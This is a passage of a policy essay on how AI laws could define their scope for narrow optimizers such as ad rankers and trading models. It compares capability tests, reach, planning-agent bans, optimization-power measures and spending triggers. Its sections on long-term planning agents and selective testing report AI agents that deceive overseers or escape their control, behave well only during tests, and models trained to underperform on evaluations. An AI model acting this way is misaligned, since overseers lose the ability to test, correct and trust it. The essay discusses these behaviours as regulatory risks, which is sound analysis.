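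Burden and colleagues propose measuring generality directly. Their test compares models with people in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They leave open how to combine the four scores, and the choice matters a lot for narrow systems. If a forecasting model could take the tests and scored 0.95 in quantitative and logical reasoning and 0.05 in each other area, its arithmetic mean would be 0.28, its geometric mean 0.10 and its harmonic mean 0.07.

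That study is one of six by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published to inform how officials apply the Act. In another, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine four public tests into one number:

| Test | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
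| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

They multiply each result (as a fraction, so 70% is 0.7) by its weight, add up the four products and subtract 5.25. The weights come from a statistical method that finds the main way models' results differ. As an illustration, the researchers set the bar at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A hypothetical model with 70%, 50%, 50% and 80% on the four tests would score 0.94, below the bar, but 85% in programming would raise its score to 1.04, above it.

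An ad ranker can't process the test questions. In the cheaper, staged version of the procedure, a model that scores below 65% on the first test isn't tested further, so even the best trading model would be excluded at that point. More specialized tests wouldn't fix this, because the researchers want to identify the most capable general models. They also recommend revising the tests and thresholds every six months, and thought in 2025 that the programming test might already be too easy.

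### Who counts as a user?

Reach seems a better fit for advertising. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, argue that a model can be risky because many people use it, even if it isn't especially capable. A slight political bias in a chatbot may hardly affect any one person, but the effects add up over millions of users. They doubt that reach alone could cause a catastrophe but think this kind of harm is almost certainly happening already. Skewed ad delivery is similar, since many trivial decisions may together have a significant effect.

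Yet Röttger and colleagues would count as users only people who interact with a model directly, for example by typing a prompt. They explicitly exclude people who see AI-curated recommendations in a social media feed, because otherwise every internet user could count as a user of every major model.

That makes sense for a chatbot whose text ends up all over the web. It makes less sense for a recommender, because a platform knows exactly whom it has shown a ranked feed, and the Digital Services Act already relies on monthly user numbers. Counting users by either method doesn't help with a trading model, because twelve people might use it while its orders affect the prices that millions of savers pay. Röttger and colleagues mention that reach could also mean use in critical settings such as financial systems, but they do not develop the idea.

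### Plans and autonomous actions

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) focus on how a system pursues its goal. They are concerned about "long-term planning agents", especially those that learn by reinforcement and "plan more effectively than humans over long horizons", in the words of the news release *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024). If people can withhold such an agent's reward, the agent has an incentive to deceive them or to end their control over it.

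Cohen and colleagues argue that testing is unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, because an agent that can deceive people could behave well during the test. They would therefore forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

An ad ranker that predicts the next click doesn't plan, but a recommender that maximizes clicks over a year has a long-term objective, as do the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, those programs weight profit 20 days away at 36% of profit today. But they are small tables of numbers that can only set a price. A ban on every system that gives weight to the distant future would cover them, so the proposal relies mostly on the condition "sufficiently capable" to exclude them, and lawmakers would again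 need a way to measure capability. Much the same is true of trading models. Cohen and colleagues want to prevent AI from escaping human control, so leaving out today's optimizers isn't a defect of their proposal.

*Position* (Osogami, 2025) suggests regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. A rule would have to consider what the actions can affect and whether they build on one another, as well as how many there are. A trading model that splits one order into 1,000 pieces takes 1,000 actions without approval, but a thermostat that switches the heating on or off 50 times a day takes as many in 20 days. Ad ranking would be hard to classify. The ranker makes an enormous number of choices, but most are separate choices about different people.

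*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits for general-purpose models and systems whose results on a broad set of tests are at most a year behind the best. That definition excludes dangerous narrow systems, but the paper suggests that regulators could add separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk. A threshold for trading might depend on how far a model's orders could move prices in a simulated crisis. This seems the most promising kind of capability rule for an optimizer because it measures what the system could do to other people rather than its general ability.

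### Measuring optimization in bits

Could a law measure optimizing power itself? Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, proposed a way to do so in 2008 in *Measuring Optimization Power*. First rank all possible outcomes by how well they satisfy the system's preferences. Then count how many are at least as good as the outcome the system achieved:

bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

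Each extra bit means the system hit a target half as large. If an ad ranker picks the best of 10 million equally likely ads, it scores log₂(10,000,000), or about 23 bits. A plain sorting routine that finds the cheapest of 10 million flights gets the same score, though nobody would call it dangerous.

| Choice | Bits |
|---|---|
| Ad ranker picks the best of 10 million ads | 23.3 |
| Sorting routine finds the cheapest of 10 million flights | 23.3 |
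| Courier software finds the best of 3,628,800 routes | 21.8 |
| Ad retrieval finds one of the best 1,000 among 10 million ads | 13.3 |
| Shift scheduler picks the best of 8 workers | 3.0 |
| Trading model chooses correctly between buying, selling and holding | 1.6 |

The last two choices have the lowest scores, but one could cost a worker a week's pay and the other could put €500 million into the market.

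The score also depends on what counts as one outcome. If a regulator treats 20 successive trading decisions as a single choice, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences, and the best one is worth 31.7 bits, even though the model hasn't changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, compares results with a default, such as what would happen if the system did nothing. The ad ranker scores 23 bits against a random choice, but only two against an older ranker that would have found an equally good ad a quarter of the time.

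Dividing the score by the computing resources used wouldn't help, because the sorting routine would then easily outscore the ad ranker. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* thought people really wanted a measure of how impressive a system is, which would need a more complicated formula. Someone replying to a later forum post, *How to measure optimisation power*, dismissed Yudkowsky's measure as having little practical use. It is still a clear definition of hitting a small target, but a legislator needs to know what the target is and who gets hurt.

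### Testing before anyone knows whether the law applies

Capability rules also have a timing problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts advising the state, points out that a developer can test a model only after building it and can observe its effects on the public only after releasing it. A duty to choose training data carefully isn't much use if the developer finds out that it applied only after training the model. Executive Order 14110 had the same weakness where its definition depended on how well a model performed dangerous tasks.

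Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. A company that never tests its model can truthfully say it knows of no dangerous capabilities.

It isn't obvious what to test an optimizer on. Public tests such as Jane Street's forecasting contest measure the accuracy of the models people enter. A regulator couldn't use them to learn how a platform's private ranking system treats women looking for work, or what a trading firm's model would do in a crash.

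Hobbhahn and colleagues also worry about selective testing, in which a developer might train a model to do badly on a test or not try hard to get good results. The invented model with 85% in programming could escape the threshold by scoring five points lower. Their remedies include exact testing instructions, a ban on training with the test questions, and a rule that the regulator's result counts if the regulator gets a much better score using the same methods.

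They also expect reputation to deter cheating, since a low score makes a chatbot look bad to customers. That would hardly deter a trading firm, which has no customers comparing models and might be happy for its rivals to think its model is mediocre. An ad platform does have to impress advertisers, but they judge it by sales rather than by its score on a regulator's test.

The simplest option is to let companies declare whether the law covers them. Under MiFID II, firms already tell regulators that they trade algorithmically, but it is much easier to establish whether a computer sets the terms of an order than whether a model is dangerously capable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that an earlier AI rule in New York led to widespread non-compliance because companies decided for themselves whether it applied.

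*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that even for compute thresholds, the EU, US and UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical way to check them.

A better answer is to use an easily measured figure to decide which systems to examine closely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and *Beyond Training* (2026) all treat compute as a first filter of this kind, as Heim and Koessler do. In Transformer's version, a regulator tests every model above the threshold and restricts only those it finds dangerous. Compute is a poor filter for optimizers, but a regulator could follow the same two stages with other measures. It could screen ad rankers by the number of people who see their choices, and trading models by their share of a market's volume. Companies know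 both figures, but only once a system is in use.

The second stage requires access. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market since August 2, 2026. An auditor with similar access to an ad ranker could submit the same job ad with pairs of user histories that differ only in recorded gender, then compare the predicted click rates. The auditor could also run a trading model through a simulated crash. These tests check for harm directly, so they don't require agreement on a general measure of capability. But a company will rarely give an auditor this access unless a law requires it, and that law needs a scope that doesn't depend on the auditor's results.

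### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by basing coverage on company spending. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research and development means developing models on extensive, diverse data with the express or foreseeable aim of enabling a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above human cognition.

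Part of their case is that properties of models go out of date. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it had more time to compute them. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, but the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would need to update a spending trigger less often.

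Some risks also have little to do with any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might have a highly capable autonomous model and a weaker one that contains dangerous biological knowledge, and the danger might arise only when the two work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

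The approach also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. A company could report regularly on what it has learned about all its systems, and separately before any major decision. This would suit continuously trained recommenders particularly well, since a platform could report every three months on how its ad ranker's behavior had changed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. The first is that a company could split its research among subsidiaries so that each spends less than $1 billion. They think courts and regulators could treat companies under common control as one, as they do in banking and labor law. That argument is convincing while only a handful of companies are near the threshold. The second is that dangerous capabilities could spread to cheaper models from smaller developers. They think regulating the largest developers would still be necessary, but admit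 they have no very good answer for the rest.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out shortly before their paper, is more skeptical of thresholds based on company characteristics. It says they could miss small but influential developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, while including huge companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. The first criticism also applies to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, since a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply would stay below any high spending threshold. The second applies more to thresholds based on head count or total revenue than to those based on spending on general-purpose AI.

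Lawfare reports that the executive branch is actively considering one version of this idea, a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind all frontier AI developers. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organization, or that its rules would stifle companies.

### A company with no general model

As written, Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger wouldn't cover an advertising or trading firm that builds only narrow models, however much it spends. A broader trigger could count spending on any kind of machine learning. The companies and figures below are invented:

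| Company | Yearly spending on general models | Yearly spending on narrow models | Covered by their trigger? | Covered if all spending counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social platform with its own chatbot | $3 billion | $4 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Advertising network | None | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |
| Trading firm | None | $1.2 billion | No | Yes |
| Drug company | None | $1.1 billion | No | Yes |
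| Shift-scheduling vendor | None | $5 million | No | No |

The social platform and the advertising network might run almost identical ad rankers, but the original trigger would cover only the platform. Even for the platform, the duties might do little about ad delivery. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to consider a developer's activities as a whole, including models that would not trigger regulation on their own. That could bring in an ad ranker if it interacted dangerously with a frontier model. But they are concerned with risks such as deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a regulator with that mandate would have little reason to ask who sees the job ads.

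The broader trigger would treat the two ad rankers alike, but it would also cover a drug company whose models only search for new molecules. The same duties would not suit every company covered, since reporting on trading in stressed markets is meaningless for the drug company, as is checking job ads for bias for the trading firm. If the law sets separate duties for each, it is largely regulating uses again, and company size only determines who is large enough to be covered.

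Company size can still be useful for that narrower purpose if lawmakers choose a measure that suits the industry. US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra supervision because their failure could damage the financial system. Similarly, a trading firm could be measured by its share of market volume, which would be better than using its research budget because a cheap model can place very large orders. No such threshold would work well for shift scheduling, where a vendor with a $5 million budget might decide the hours of 100,000 people who work for hundreds of employers.
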